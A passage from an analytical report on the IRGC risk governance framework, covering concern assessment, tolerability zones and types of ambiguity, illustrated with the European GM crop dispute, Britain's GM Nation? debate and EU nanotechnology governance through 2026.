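Researchers can use surveys, focus groups and structured hearings. Renn cites a list the British Treasury drafted in 2004 that covers how familiar people are with the hazard, how well they understand it, whether its effects seem fair, how much they dread it, whether they feel anyone controls it, and how much they trust those in charge. Economists add estimates of costs such as lost trade and legal claims, which can far exceed the physical damage. For example, a food scare can ruin farmers without making anyone ill.

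Renn also describes a separate proposal that followed a review of the WBGU's criteria by experts and risk managers. It divides the criterion of mobilisation into unfairness, psychological stress, the potential for conflict, and effects that spread to other fields, such as financial markets or trust in institutions.

Renn distinguishes concern assessment, which is research on the public, from participation. He wants scientific analysis to dominate the appraisal, and would involve stakeholders and citizens directly at this stage only if they have knowledge that would improve it. A resident might therefore answer a questionnaire during the appraisal and join a citizen panel later to discuss what to do.

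Under the IRGC's rule for combining the two halves, all groups have "the same right" to raise their concerns, but how far an activity affects those concerns is primarily a question for people with the knowledge, skills or experience to measure it. This is a compromise between two views that Renn rejects. One is that only scientific concepts of risk are valid and that officials should correct the public's mistakes. The other is that science is one story among many, and that everyone concerned should negotiate which concept of risk to use.

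Suppose a company wants to store gas under a village. Engineers put the annual chance of a serious leak at 1 in 100,000. A survey finds that the villagers worry more about lorries on the school road, and about whether the company would tell them if something went wrong. Under the IRGC's rule, the engineers can't dismiss the lorries as irrelevant, but a traffic specialist, rather than a village vote, determines how many there will be each day.

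The rule works less well for the worry about honesty. A researcher can find out how many villagers distrust the company and whether it has hidden leaks elsewhere, but cannot measure how much secrecy a village should put up with. For concerns such as honesty and fairness, experts can describe what people think and what the company has done, but judgments about what is acceptable have to wait for the evaluation.

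IRGC cites the North Sea herring fishery as evidence that concern assessment helps. Regulators ignored signs that stocks were low, and the fishery collapsed in 1975. When similar signs appeared in 1995, twelve years or more after the fishery reopened, regulators quickly imposed quotas, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. IRGC credits both scientific assessment and attention to the concerns of fishermen and the industry, who took part in the decision. However, the quotas may have worked because they came early, and regulators already had one collapse to learn from. The case shows that fishermen can accept a short-term loss, but not how much studying their concerns contributed.

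### The traffic-light model

The tolerability judgement comes next. Renn calls a risk acceptable if it is so low that it needs no further reduction. He calls it tolerable if the activity is worth pursuing for its benefits but needs further safety measures within reasonable limits, and intolerable if society should not run it at all. For natural hazards, which people can't abandon, the judgement applies to protective measures such as building codes.

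Renn shows these categories on a diagram with probability on the vertical axis and the extent of the consequences on the horizontal axis. Acceptable risks lie in a green zone near the corner where both are low, intolerable risks in a red zone where both are high, and tolerable risks in a yellow zone between them. The diagram closely resembles the WBGU's graph of normal, intermediate and intolerable areas.

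Drawing the two boundaries is one of the hardest tasks in the process. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has compared chemical risks with other risks to find these boundaries. In the Basel area of Switzerland, officials tried a round table with industry, environmentalists and neighbourhood groups. The participants eventually agreed on temporary boundaries, on the understanding that these would become stricter as safety measures improved.

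The IRGC is inconsistent about how benefits affect the red zone. In his glossary, Renn defines an intolerable risk as one that society rejects "no matter what benefits arise". The diagram in the 2017 text describes it as a risk that far outweighs the benefit, so a large enough benefit could make it tolerable. Neither axis of the diagram measures benefit, so two activities at the same point could deserve different colours.

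The examples in the 2017 text raise a similar problem. IRGC's example of an acceptable risk is the Internet of Things (everyday objects with a network connection). It lists serious dangers, including hacking that could cause physical accidents, but says users accept them for comfort and convenience. By IRGC's own definitions, a risk that people take for its benefits and that still needs safety measures is tolerable, not acceptable. The example describes what users put up with rather than judging that the risk needs no reduction.

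Government policy on the other two examples varies by country. Some governments kept building nuclear power plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011, while others decided to close theirs. As of 2017, Germany, France, Canada and Australia banned gene editing in human embryos, while Britain had licensed research on them and China allowed it on embryos that could not develop. Engineers and biologists in these countries read the same journals, so evidence alone probably does not explain the difference.

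The diagram is also of little use without a probability. If assessors know how bad an accident would be but not how likely it is, they can draw only a vertical line, which may run through all three colours. If two experts disagree about the probability, the diagram has two points. A manager then needs to know the kind of disagreement, because the IRGC sends different kinds to different people.

### Management and communication

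Once a risk has a colour, managers know roughly what to do. They can leave acceptable risks to companies and individuals, who may still buy insurance. They should end or replace an activity whose risk is intolerable. Most of their work therefore concerns tolerable risks and risks whose colour is disputed.

For these, managers can avoid the risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer, or knowingly retain it. Renn advises them to compare the options by their effectiveness, cost, side effects, sustainability, fairness, legality, ethics and public acceptability. An option can do well on some criteria and badly on others. For example, a steep tax on old diesel cars might clean the air cheaply but fall mostly on people who can't afford new ones.

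Controversy can affect the outcome at this stage even if the danger is modest. Renn advises managers to replace the activity when a risk is intolerable, and often when it is tolerable but highly disputed. He adds that they should first make sure the substitute isn't worse. An opponent who can't show that a product is dangerous may therefore succeed by prolonging the dispute.

The 2017 text puts more emphasis on what happens after a decision. IRGC recommends planned adaptive regulation, in which an agency adopts a rule with a set review date, monitors the results until then, and funds research on the open questions. American and European regulators have used this approach for air quality standards, and the Dutch for flood management. It suits risks that change slowly enough for the research to finish before the review.

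Communication accompanies every stage. Renn describes three approaches that risk professionals have taken to it. At first they compared risks, telling people who accepted one danger that they ought to accept any smaller one. When this failed, they turned to public relations, which persuaded many people to give up unhealthy habits but did little to reconcile them to nuclear plants or food additives. The third approach, which the IRGC favours, is a two-way exchange in which the professionals also expect to learn.

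The IRGC's example of failed communication is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. After weeks of small tremors, seven members of a national risk commission met the local authorities, who hoped for reassurance. The scientists told them that the evidence was uncertain. The authorities then urged residents to stay calm and, leaving out this uncertainty, said the scientists had concluded that no major earthquake was impending. One struck six days after the meeting. A court convicted the commission's members of manslaughter, and the scientists were not finally cleared until 2015.

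### Interpretative and normative ambiguity

In the white paper, Renn defines ambiguity as the existence of several meaningful and legitimate interpretations of "accepted" assessment results. "Accepted" means that the people involved agree on what the assessors found. In decision theory, by contrast, ambiguity means that people lack a single probability.

Interpretative ambiguity is disagreement about what a result means, for example whether it is harmful. Renn's main example is a study in which brain activity increases when people are exposed to electromagnetic radiation. Scientists can accept the measurements and still disagree about whether the increase is an adverse effect or just a bodily response with no health consequences. His other examples are low-dose radiation, food supplements and hormone treatment of cattle.

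Normative ambiguity arises when people disagree about whether a risk is tolerable because they have different values or standards. Scientists know the dangers of smoking well, but some governments leave the choice to the smoker while others try to reduce or ban smoking. Renn considers the statistics on cycle helmets similarly clear, yet some countries require helmets and others don't want to restrict cyclists' freedom.

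Renn distinguishes disputes over evidence, over values and over both, and says who should judge whether the risk is tolerable in each case.

If they dispute only the evidence, he leaves the judgement to the experts who assess risks and concerns. Everyone agrees on what would be tolerable, so the experts only need to work out where the risk lies on the diagram. They can also suggest safety measures but don't choose between them.

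If people dispute only the values, as with smoking and helmets, the managers should organise a discussion of those values, because a government could not work out how much a cyclist's freedom is worth from more data on head injuries.

If they dispute both, the work has to be divided, as in Renn's example of climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, has produced a shared account of the risks and of what remains uncertain. Governments must then decide how much to focus on preventing climate change and how much on limiting the damage. Renn treats this choice as a question of values.

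### Where disagreement among experts belongs

Two experts who disagree about a probability do not seem to fit these definitions of ambiguity, since neither accepts the other's result. Elsewhere in the white paper, Renn places such disputes under complexity, writing that complex risks often involve major scientific dissent about how a dose is related to its effect or how well a safety measure works. Ambiguity covers disputes about what the findings mean for health and the environment, and he says that many disputes about risk are of this kind rather than about methods, measurements or doses.

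On this reading, a dispute over probabilities starts with the experts. If they can't narrow the range enough, it moves up one level of the escalator and is treated as an uncertain risk. The general public takes part only if there is also a conflict over meaning or values.

But Renn's first case, "ambiguity on evidence", doesn't fit this reading. In his example, one expert says there is nothing to worry about and another says the risk needs watching. To help them, he recommends an exceedance probability curve, which shows the chance that losses will exceed any given amount. For earthquake damage to homes in Seattle, an analyst would list the possible earthquakes, estimate how likely and how destructive each one is, and work out the chance that losses will exceed $1 billion, $2 billion and so on. Two further curves show the margin of error.

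Such a curve is useful for experts who disagree about how likely an earthquake is or how much damage it would do, because it makes them state their assumptions. It would not help the two scientists with the brain study, who agree on the measurements but disagree about whether a more active brain is a damaged one. Renn therefore defined interpretative ambiguity as a dispute about meaning but recommended a tool for disputes about probability and size.

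The white paper is also inconsistent about who should deal with interpretative ambiguity. The first case leaves it to experts. But Renn's summary of management strategies has a single row for all risks with high ambiguity, and it prescribes participatory discourse, the widest level of the escalator. The text before the summary describes risks on which people disagree about both the information and the values, and perhaps Renn meant the row only for those. But he gives no other row for a risk with interpretative ambiguity alone, so an official who relied on the summary would invite the public into a dispute that the first case reserves for specialists.

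*A Framework of Adaptive Risk Governance for Urban Planning* describes Renn and Klinke's later revision of the process. The revision renames the early stages, separates characterisation from evaluation, and gives more attention to whether institutions can learn from earlier cases and have the money, staff and data they need. It also renames the third challenge "socio-political ambiguity". Interpretative ambiguity still means different interpretations of the same observations, but the paper adds that it is "not restricted to expert dissent", since laypeople judge risks by features such as familiarity and control. That wording implies that expert dissent counts as ambiguity, at least when the experts are looking at the same data.

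In its 2017 text, IRGC defines ambiguity more broadly, as the result of divergent perspectives on a risk, "including the likelihood and severity" of the possible harm. The definition does not require anyone to accept the assessment, and it does not distinguish interpretative from normative ambiguity. Because it includes perspectives on likelihood, a dispute between two experts about a probability now counts as ambiguity.

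The IRGC may not have intended such a large change. It presents the 2017 text as an introduction that summarises the white paper, and the passage then describes ethical and economic controversies in which people's values differ widely. The definition may be loosely worded, but it is the last official one, and an agency that started from the 2017 text would have no reason to read it more narrowly.

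The earlier pesticide example illustrates the consequences. One expert put the chance that the pesticide would wipe out the local bees at 2%, and the other put it at 12%.

| Basis for classifying the dispute | Class | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| What the 2005 text says about complex risks | Complex, then uncertain if the gap remains | Experts, then officials and interest groups as well |
| The first of the three cases in 2005 | Ambiguous, because the evidence is in dispute | Experts on risks and concerns |
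| The summary of strategies in 2005, if the dispute counts as ambiguous | Ambiguous | The wider public as well |
| The 2017 definition | Ambiguous | The wider public as well |

The 2017 text also defines uncertainty partly by how confident the analysts are. If both experts say their figures are little more than guesses, the risk is uncertain, and the agency should be cautious and allow only small steps. If each is sure of his own figure, the risk looks ambiguous, and the agency should hold a public debate. But the regulator knows equally little about the bees in both cases, since the only difference is how confident the experts are.

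The first row of the table makes the most sense for a dispute that is really about a number, because a public debate about values can't settle it. The broader reading is more useful when the public has reason to distrust the experts. If the manufacturer pays the optimist and a campaign group pays the pessimist, a panel of specialists may agree on 5% without convincing the public. People will then want to know who chose the experts, and bee specialists can't answer that any better than anyone else.

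### Three other kinds of ambiguity

In 2014, Johansen and Rausand doubted that anyone could separate the white paper's two kinds of ambiguity. They found both categories vague and closely related, and said that either can be a source of the other.

The white paper's examples support them. Whether extra brain activity is harmful depends partly on evidence, such as whether it leads to illness later, and partly on a value judgement about whether a change in someone's brain counts as harm even if the person never falls ill. Renn lists the definition of an adverse effect among the conventions that scientists and managers choose during pre-assessment. If they have chosen one, the brain study should not be ambiguous under it. Anyone who still objects is disputing the convention, and had no say in it unless the scientists and managers invited them.

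The helmet example is also less clear than it looks. Researchers have argued about whether compulsory helmets put people off cycling. If they do, some people would lose more from exercising less than they gained in safety. A cyclist who opposes the law may be defending her freedom, disputing the health figures, or citing the figures because they sound better than an objection about freedom.

Johansen and Rausand define ambiguity more broadly. In their definition, information about a risk is ambiguous when there are several interpretations of its basis, content or implications. Ambiguity can therefore arise at any stage. They divide its sources into three categories, which would apply to the two bee experts as follows.

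Linguistic ambiguity occurs when a statement has more than one possible meaning. One expert may use "wipe out the bees" to mean that most hives die in one winter, while another uses it to mean that bees never return, so their estimates would refer to different events. Johansen and Rausand quote a joke by the risk analyst Stan Kaplan that half the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings, and the other half from people using different words with the same meaning.

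Contextual ambiguity occurs when people work from different but legitimate premises. The optimist may have assumed that farmers follow the label instructions, and the pessimist that some will spray too much. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the regulator might want to know the risk under each.

Normative ambiguity, in their sense, is a conflict or inconsistency of values anywhere in the assessment. The optimist may have counted only honeybees because farmers depend on them, while the pessimist included wild bees because he thinks they matter for their own sake. Such differences in values can affect the estimate itself, whereas Renn's version concerns whether people can tolerate the final result.

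Johansen and Rausand recommend a different response to each kind of ambiguity. If the ambiguity is mainly linguistic, the analysts should define their terms, redo the work from the point where the confusion began, and let the responsible manager decide as usual. If it is mainly contextual, the manager should compare the different descriptions of the risk with experts and stakeholders. They don't want to remove all contextual ambiguity, because a manager can learn more from several perspectives than from one. If it is mainly normative, they recommend deliberation, using the risk analysis to help people discuss which trade-offs they would accept.

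This approach has a practical advantage over the IRGC's versions. An official can ask the experts what they mean and what they have assumed before she classifies a gap between estimates of 2% and 12% as complexity, uncertainty or ambiguity. Asking may take an afternoon, and she may find that the gap disappears or that it comes from something she can look up.

But their categories overlap too. Johansen and Rausand call normative ambiguity a special variant of contextual ambiguity, and in their checklist they assign all three kinds to tasks such as analysing consequences and setting decision criteria. The pessimist who counts wild bees may be following his values or just the standard method in his field, and may not know which. Johansen and Rausand wrote for engineers who assess major accidents. They call their procedure very coarse and offer it as a starting point for research. It also works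 best when the experts can explain why they differ. If both understand each other's terms and premises but still say 2% and 12% because one has more faith in a particular model, the procedure cannot narrow the gap any further.

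## Genetically modified crops in Europe, 1998–2026

IRGC uses the European dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops to illustrate ambiguity. It describes an industry that promotes the technology and a public that fears harm, doubts the benefits and distrusts safety evidence because the companies seeking approval produce it. Part of this dispute is about evidence rather than values. The first official response IRGC mentions is precaution, which its framework prescribes for uncertain risks. Over almost thirty years, Europeans have tried precaution, expert assessment and public debate.

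### A moratorium, a trade ruling and an opt-out

According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the first GM foods, such as a tomato paste, reached British shops in the mid-1990s with little controversy. Public opinion changed after American and Canadian exporters shipped soya to Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers couldn't tell them apart. Trust in official assurances was already low. In 1996 British ministers had admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of telling the public beef was safe.

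Between October 1998 and May 2004, the EU authorised no new GM crop. People call this a de facto moratorium because no law required it. National governments voted on each application, and in June 1999 five of them declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products.

A 2001 EU directive required an environmental risk assessment before anyone released a GM organism and monitoring afterwards, and it limited each approval to ten years. Two regulations of 2003 required labels on GM food and animal feed, and records tracing GM products through the supply chain. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), founded in 2002, took over the scientific assessment.

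The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported GM crops, had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused undue delay. It also ruled against six countries that had banned crops the EU had already approved, because no risk assessment supported the bans. Trade rules allow provisional precautions when scientific evidence is insufficient, but the panel thought there was enough evidence for a risk assessment, since the EU's own committees had done one. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe.

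Some governments kept or introduced bans anyway. In 2013 Italy prohibited MON 810, a maize that produces its own insecticide, and the following year the farmer Giorgio Fidenato planted it despite the ban. EUbusiness reports that the Italian authorities asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the precautionary principle could justify an emergency ban. In 2017 the court ruled that a country could not impose an emergency ban on an approved crop without evidence of a serious risk.

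By then Italy had another way to ban it. Under Directive 2015/412, a government can ask for its territory to be left out of a crop's approval without giving a reason. If the company that holds the approval doesn't object within 30 days, the ban takes effect. If it does, the government can still ban the crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, as long as these don't conflict with EFSA's assessment.

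Many countries used the directive to keep MON 810 out of all or part of their territory. Italian officials ordered Fidenato to destroy his maize and fined him, and he went to court again. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026), a summary of its February judgment, confirms that Italy's new ban is lawful. The procedure Italy used this time did not require it to justify the ban, whereas in the earlier case it had argued that the maize might be unsafe and lost.

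### What the food safety authority could answer

Under EU law, EFSA assesses GM crops, and the Commission and national governments decide whether to allow them. The dispute involved several kinds of questions, only some of them scientific.

| Question | Kind | What EFSA could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Does the insecticide in MON 810 harm people who eat the maize? | Factual | An answer based on tests of the protein and the grain |
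| How many butterflies would its pollen kill near a field? | Factual | An estimate with a margin of error |
| What would thirty years of cultivation do to wild plants and insects? | Uncertainty | An account of what nobody knows, and a monitoring plan |
| Is a field with fewer weeds damaged or well managed? | Interpretative ambiguity | A count of the weeds |
| Should shoppers be able to avoid GM food that is safe? | Normative ambiguity | Nothing |
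| Who should pay to keep GM pollen out of organic crops? | Normative ambiguity | Estimates of how far pollen travels |

If EFSA estimated that pollen would kill one in every thousand butterflies near a maize field, a government would still have to decide whether that was too many, and whether to compare that loss with losses in an unsprayed field or in one sprayed with a chemical insecticide.

In 2009 EFSA concluded that MON 810 was as safe as ordinary maize for people and animals. It also repeatedly found that the governments banning the crop had no new evidence of danger. But when EU governments voted on GM crops, they often failed to reach the required majority for or against, so the decision passed to the Commission, which usually approved the crop. EFSA could tell a government that its evidence was weak, but had no authority to consider objections to seed patents or industrial farming.

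### Britain's three reviews, 2002–2004

The British government tried something close to Klinke and Renn's rule of sending factual questions to experts and value questions to citizens. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) traces the idea to an official advisory commission on farm biotechnology, which in 2001 urged the government to "expose, respect and embrace" differences of view about GM crops. In 2002 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced a science review, an economic review and a public debate called "GM Nation?".

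Field trials were already under way. In 1998 the government's wildlife advisers, English Nature, had raised concerns about crops modified to survive a weedkiller. A farmer can spray such a crop during the growing season and kill almost every other plant in the field, including weeds that feed insects and birds. Researchers tested GM beet, maize and oilseed rape on roughly 60 to 70 fields per crop. They planted half of each field with a GM variety and half with an ordinary one, then compared the weeds and insects in the two halves. Campaigners attacked some of the sites.

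An independent steering board, with members from all sides of the dispute, oversaw the GM Nation? public debate. The process began with nine small workshops in November 2002. Eight were for people who weren't already involved in the issue, so that their questions could shape the debate. The main debate ran for six weeks in June and July 2003. About 1,000 people attended six national meetings, local authorities and other large organisations hosted about 40 more, and voluntary groups held over 600. In all, about 20,000 people took part, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires.

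Anyone could attend these meetings, so the organisers also recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population for ten closed groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, the members read about GM crops, talked to other people and kept diaries.

The final report found that people were generally uneasy about GM crops, that few wanted farmers to start growing them soon, and that many distrusted both the government and multinational companies. Just over half of those who answered the open questionnaire wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. Members of the closed groups were less certain and preferred delay to a permanent ban. After two weeks they were more convinced of some possible benefits, especially in medicine, but also more worried about the risks.

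### The evaluation and the decision

Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, were not paid by the organisers. They found that many participants enjoyed the main meetings and thought the organisers had run them fairly. But the participants were not very representative of the public and tended to be more negative about GM food.

The open questionnaires came from people who had chosen to respond, so the evaluators commissioned a survey that put the same questions about attitudes to GM to 1,363 people, weighted to match the British population. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) used the survey to look for bias in the questionnaires in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*. The evaluators concluded that outright opposition in Britain was probably lower than the debate suggested.

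Although the self-selected participants exaggerated the strength of public opposition, the public leaned the same way. Novotny (2004), a critic of the government's policy, points out in *Decision on Commercial Growing of GM Maize* that both the debate and an opinion poll found many more people against eating GM food than in favour.

Many people also criticised the separation of the debate from the other reviews. The science review's first report came out three days after the debate ended, and the field trial results followed in October. Participants therefore had to discuss the risks without the evidence the government had commissioned.

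In the field trials, GM beet and oilseed rape generally supported fewer weeds and insects than the ordinary varieties, while GM maize supported more. But most farmers in the trials had treated the ordinary maize with atrazine or a similar weedkiller that the EU was about to ban. A later analysis found that GM maize's advantage for wildlife would shrink, but not disappear, once these weedkillers were banned.

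On 9 March 2004, Beckett announced the government's decision to Parliament (statement reproduced in SeedQuest, 2004). She opposed growing the beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU using the spraying methods tested in the trials. She agreed in principle to growing the maize, provided that farmers grew it as in the trials or in another way that did not harm the environment, and that the company studied the effect of the atrazine ban.

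The maize still needed approval for the national seed list, which required the agreement of the Scottish and Welsh governments. FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004) quotes campaigners who expected both governments to be reluctant. Within weeks the company, Bayer, withdrew the maize, saying the government's conditions had made it uneconomic.

Rowe and colleagues judged that the public debate had little influence on the decision and saw no clear use of its results. Beckett's decisions on the three crops closely matched the results of the field trials. She partly addressed public concerns by promising to consult on keeping GM crops apart from others and on compensating farmers for contamination. But the trials couldn't address distrust of companies or the question of whether Britain should have GM farming at all.

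### GM Nation? and the framework

The workshops fitted the IRGC's idea of pre-assessment well, since ordinary people helped decide what to discuss. The later stages of GM Nation? fitted the framework less well because they mixed concern assessment with participation, which the IRGC keeps separate. The open questionnaires were poor research because respondents selected themselves, and the open meetings had no defined role in the decision.

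The closed groups most resembled the citizen panels that Renn recommends for ambiguous risks, but they had only 77 members and no power to recommend a policy. If ministers had asked them for a recommendation and promised to answer it publicly, the government would at least have had to explain any disagreement.

GM Nation? also lacked most of the conditions that the US National Research Council later associated with good participation. The steering board didn't give the evaluators its final objectives until after the first workshop, and many people thought the £500,000 budget was too small. The debate is therefore weak evidence against public deliberation in general, and better evidence of what can happen when a government organises a debate quickly with a decision already approaching.

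After a better debate, ministers would still have faced the question of how to choose when scientific, economic and public evidence conflict, which Pidgeon (2004) raises in *Perceptions and Public Policy*. Scientists might say a crop is safe and economists that it would save farmers money, while citizens say they don't want it. In its framework, the IRGC tells managers to weigh all three kinds of evidence but does not say how much each should count.

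### Gene editing reopens the dispute

Directive 2015/412 let European countries make different decisions about growing GM crops without settling which was right. This addresses people's objections to GM farming in their own country but not objections to GM animal feed, because a country that bans cultivation must still allow imports of approved products. The Court of Justice cited this continued trade when it held that Italy's ban did not restrict the free movement of goods.

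The dispute resumed over gene editing, which can alter a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the existing GM law covered plants produced this way. The Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and on 17 June 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on "new genomic techniques". According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the GM rules continue to cover gene-edited plants.

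Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), a British government summary, explains the regulation's two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could arise naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, companies can sell the plants without a risk assessment, although organic farmers can't use them. All other plants from these techniques fall into category 2, where most GM rules still apply.

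Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* adds that, at Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't be in category 1. A plant can therefore be excluded for its traits, however small the change to its DNA. Traits like these were central to the earlier dispute, in both the British field trials and Italy's ban on MON 810.

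The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026) show that six governments voted against the regulation in April and three abstained. Austria objected that the criteria for category 1 lacked a sound scientific basis, which is largely a factual complaint. Slovenia worried about unintended genetic changes and a lack of tools to detect them, and called for precaution. Slovakia mainly wanted labels that would let consumers choose. Austria also worried that patents would drive small plant breeders out of the market, while Croatia and Hungary wanted each country to be able to refuse any gene-edited crop, which the regulation allows only for category 2.

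Slovakia has since challenged the regulation at the Court of Justice, and German organic plant breeders have brought a separate case at the EU's General Court. According to SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports the Slovak case, Slovakia argues that the 2018 ruling classed all these plants as GM organisms, so the same rules must apply to them. That ruling interpreted a law that the EU can amend, so Slovakia will probably need a stronger argument, perhaps based on the precautionary principle in the EU treaties.

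Scientists also disagree about the regulation. The Slovak Academy of Sciences supports it, although the Slovak government is challenging it. *Slovak Academy of Science ignores science to support NGT Regulation*, by ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of GM crops, argues that no scientific evidence supports the regulation.

England already has similar rules under a 2023 act and 2025 regulations. A judge has since ruled that ministers made the regulations unlawfully. The High Court was due to consider in November what to do about them (Case, 2026, *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*).

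The objections to the 2026 regulation are largely those Europeans raised in the late 1990s, about unknown effects, labels and the power of seed companies. The opt-out reduced the conflict over who could ban MON 810, but there is little sign that it brought people closer to agreement.

### Safety evidence and values

Many scientists think that treating GM crops as a dispute over values gave too little weight to the evidence. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years and concluded that GM organisms were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than other foods. On this view, calling the risk "ambiguous" means treating a well-tested finding and an unsupported fear as equally legitimate.

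A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, raised a related concern that people who hear only about unquantified hazards in the public debate on GM technology can't weigh them against the benefits. The 2015 opt-out is open to a similar criticism because it lets a government ban a crop without giving a reason. Voters may then assume that the government thinks the crop is dangerous.

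Others make the opposite complaint, that officials treated a dispute over values as if it were only about safety. Pidgeon argues that risk controversies also depend on history, trust and how well institutions have performed. Before 2015, a government that wanted to ban an approved crop because its voters disliked industrial farming had to claim that the crop was dangerous. EFSA could then reject the claim without anyone considering the voters' actual objection. Governments also had a reason to exaggerate weak studies, which probably made it harder for the public to judge the evidence.

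This second complaint explains more of the European dispute. Several governments kept their bans after EFSA rejected their safety arguments, and Austria's concern about patents would remain even if every gene-edited plant were harmless. But the first complaint is right that the evidence on the safety of eating approved GM foods is strong, and a citizen panel's conclusions don't change how toxic those foods are.

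Evidence can also support rejecting a crop. The British government rejected GM beet and oilseed rape because of measurements in farmers' fields, although it also had to judge that having fewer weeds and insects was a harm.

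## Nanotechnology and synthetic biology, 2006–2026

European regulators were already arguing over GM crops when the IRGC published its framework. The IRGC then tried the framework on two technologies not yet known to have caused harm, publishing a white paper on nanotechnology in 2006 and guidelines on synthetic biology in 2010.

### Four generations of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology uses structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across, and a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. Materials can behave differently at this size, partly because smaller particles have more surface for their weight. Grinding a powder's particles to a tenth of their original diameter gives each gram ten times as much surface available to react.

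Mihail Roco of the US National Science Foundation led the white paper with Renn. In *Nanotechnology Risk Governance*, a summary of the white paper, Roco and Renn (2018) repeat a forecast from 2000 that products worth $1 trillion would depend on nanotechnology by 2015. They expected four generations of products, each harder to predict than the one before.

| Generation | Expected from | Examples | Class |
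|---|---|---|---|
| Passive structures, with stable properties | 2000 | Coatings, particles in cosmetics | Complex |
| Active structures, which change during use | 2005 | Targeted cancer drugs, sensors | Uncertain |
| Systems of many nanostructures | 2010 | Artificial organs | Uncertain and ambiguous |
| Systems designed molecule by molecule | 2015–2020 | Molecules that assemble themselves | Uncertain and ambiguous |

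In 2004 two researchers at the British think tank Demos warned that nanotechnology companies could face the kind of public backlash that had hit GM crops. They wanted public debate to start at an earlier stage of research, according to Pincock's *Avoiding a nanotech backlash*.

Roco and Renn treated passive structures as mainly a problem for toxicologists. Studies had shown that large doses of some nanoparticles could inflame tissue even if the material was otherwise harmless, and that some particles could travel along nerves into the brain. They expected people to argue about whether products of the three later generations were desirable at all. Their version of the traffic-light diagram has a fourth category, "not defined", for cases such as brain modification.

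The "complex" label for passive structures is questionable. Roco and Renn themselves said the main problem was poor understanding of toxicity and exposure, and they expected conflict over how much precaution was necessary. In the IRGC's terms, that sounds at least partly like an uncertain risk.

Participants at a July 2006 conference on the white paper in Switzerland raised related objections. Some wanted someone to watch for new uncertainties that would change how passive structures were classified. Others thought that ethical and social questions were already critical for products on sale, so the public should have the same role in both debates. A few complained that the account of the later generations was so general that it could describe any technology.

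For passive structures, Roco and Renn recommended standard tests of toxicity and exposure, agreed names for the materials, and studies of each product from manufacture to disposal. Because there were no rules specific to nanotechnology, they proposed voluntary international codes until governments could write some. For the later generations, they added scenario exercises, regular reviews of the institutions in charge, and public debate about particular uses, with industry and campaign groups involved from the start. They also advised against discussing "nanotechnology" as a single category, because an accident with one product might then discredit all the others.

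### Definitions, registration and a missing council

The EU first had to decide what counted as a nanomaterial. In 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition under which at least half of a material's particles must measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. The threshold is based on the number of particles rather than their weight, and the two measures can give very different results. For example, a powder with 60 round particles of 50 nanometres for every 40 of 500 nanometres qualifies as a nanomaterial because 60% of its particles are small enough. Those particles make up only about 0.15% of the powder's weight, since each large particle weighs a thousand times as much as a small one.

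Since January 2020, companies registering a chemical under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, have also had to provide safety information on any nanoscale forms of it. Food, cosmetics and medicines have their own laws. Aitken, Florin and colleagues reported in *Development of conditions for an Organisational Form for Nano Risk Governance* (2022) that these laws still defined nanomaterials differently, although officials were working to align them.

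Roco and Renn's scheme would class the risk from food-grade titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as complex, because some of its particles are nanoscale and passive. In 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider the pigment safe in food, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned it in food the next year, but Britain did not. The EU's reason was missing knowledge, which puts the risk outside the complex class and calls for precaution in the IRGC's scheme.

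Three EU research projects, Gov4Nano, NANORIGO and RiskGONE, made the most direct attempt to build an institution on the IRGC framework. According to its description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, Gov4Nano would "design and establish" a council for nano risk governance. Together the three projects had €18.3 million and 82 partners, and they ran from January 2019 to February 2023, according to the *NMBP 13 2nd Newsletter* (2020).

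The projects did not establish the council. By December 2022, Aitken and colleagues were instead offering three options for an "organisational form": a round table where companies, regulators, scientists and campaigners could discuss disputed issues, a larger "House" that would also look after data and tools, or leaving the work to existing bodies. The EU had meanwhile adopted a new chemicals strategy with its own expert groups, which left less room for a separate council. The projects had also broadened their subject from nanomaterials to advanced materials in general (Gov4Nano, *NMBP 13 Joint Conference at OECD Short summary report*, 2023).

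The projects left behind a website where companies and regulators can look up test methods, data and rules. Isigonis, Bouman and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Nano Risk Governance Portal supporting risk governance of nanomaterials* that a steering committee of its developers runs the site and could hand it over to a more formal organisation if one appears. RiskGONE also evaluated and adapted more than 20 test methods and guidance documents, according to its final report on CORDIS. The projects therefore delivered much of what Roco and Renn had wanted for complex risks, but little of the permanent forum that uncertain and ambiguous risks would need.

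### The backlash that didn't come

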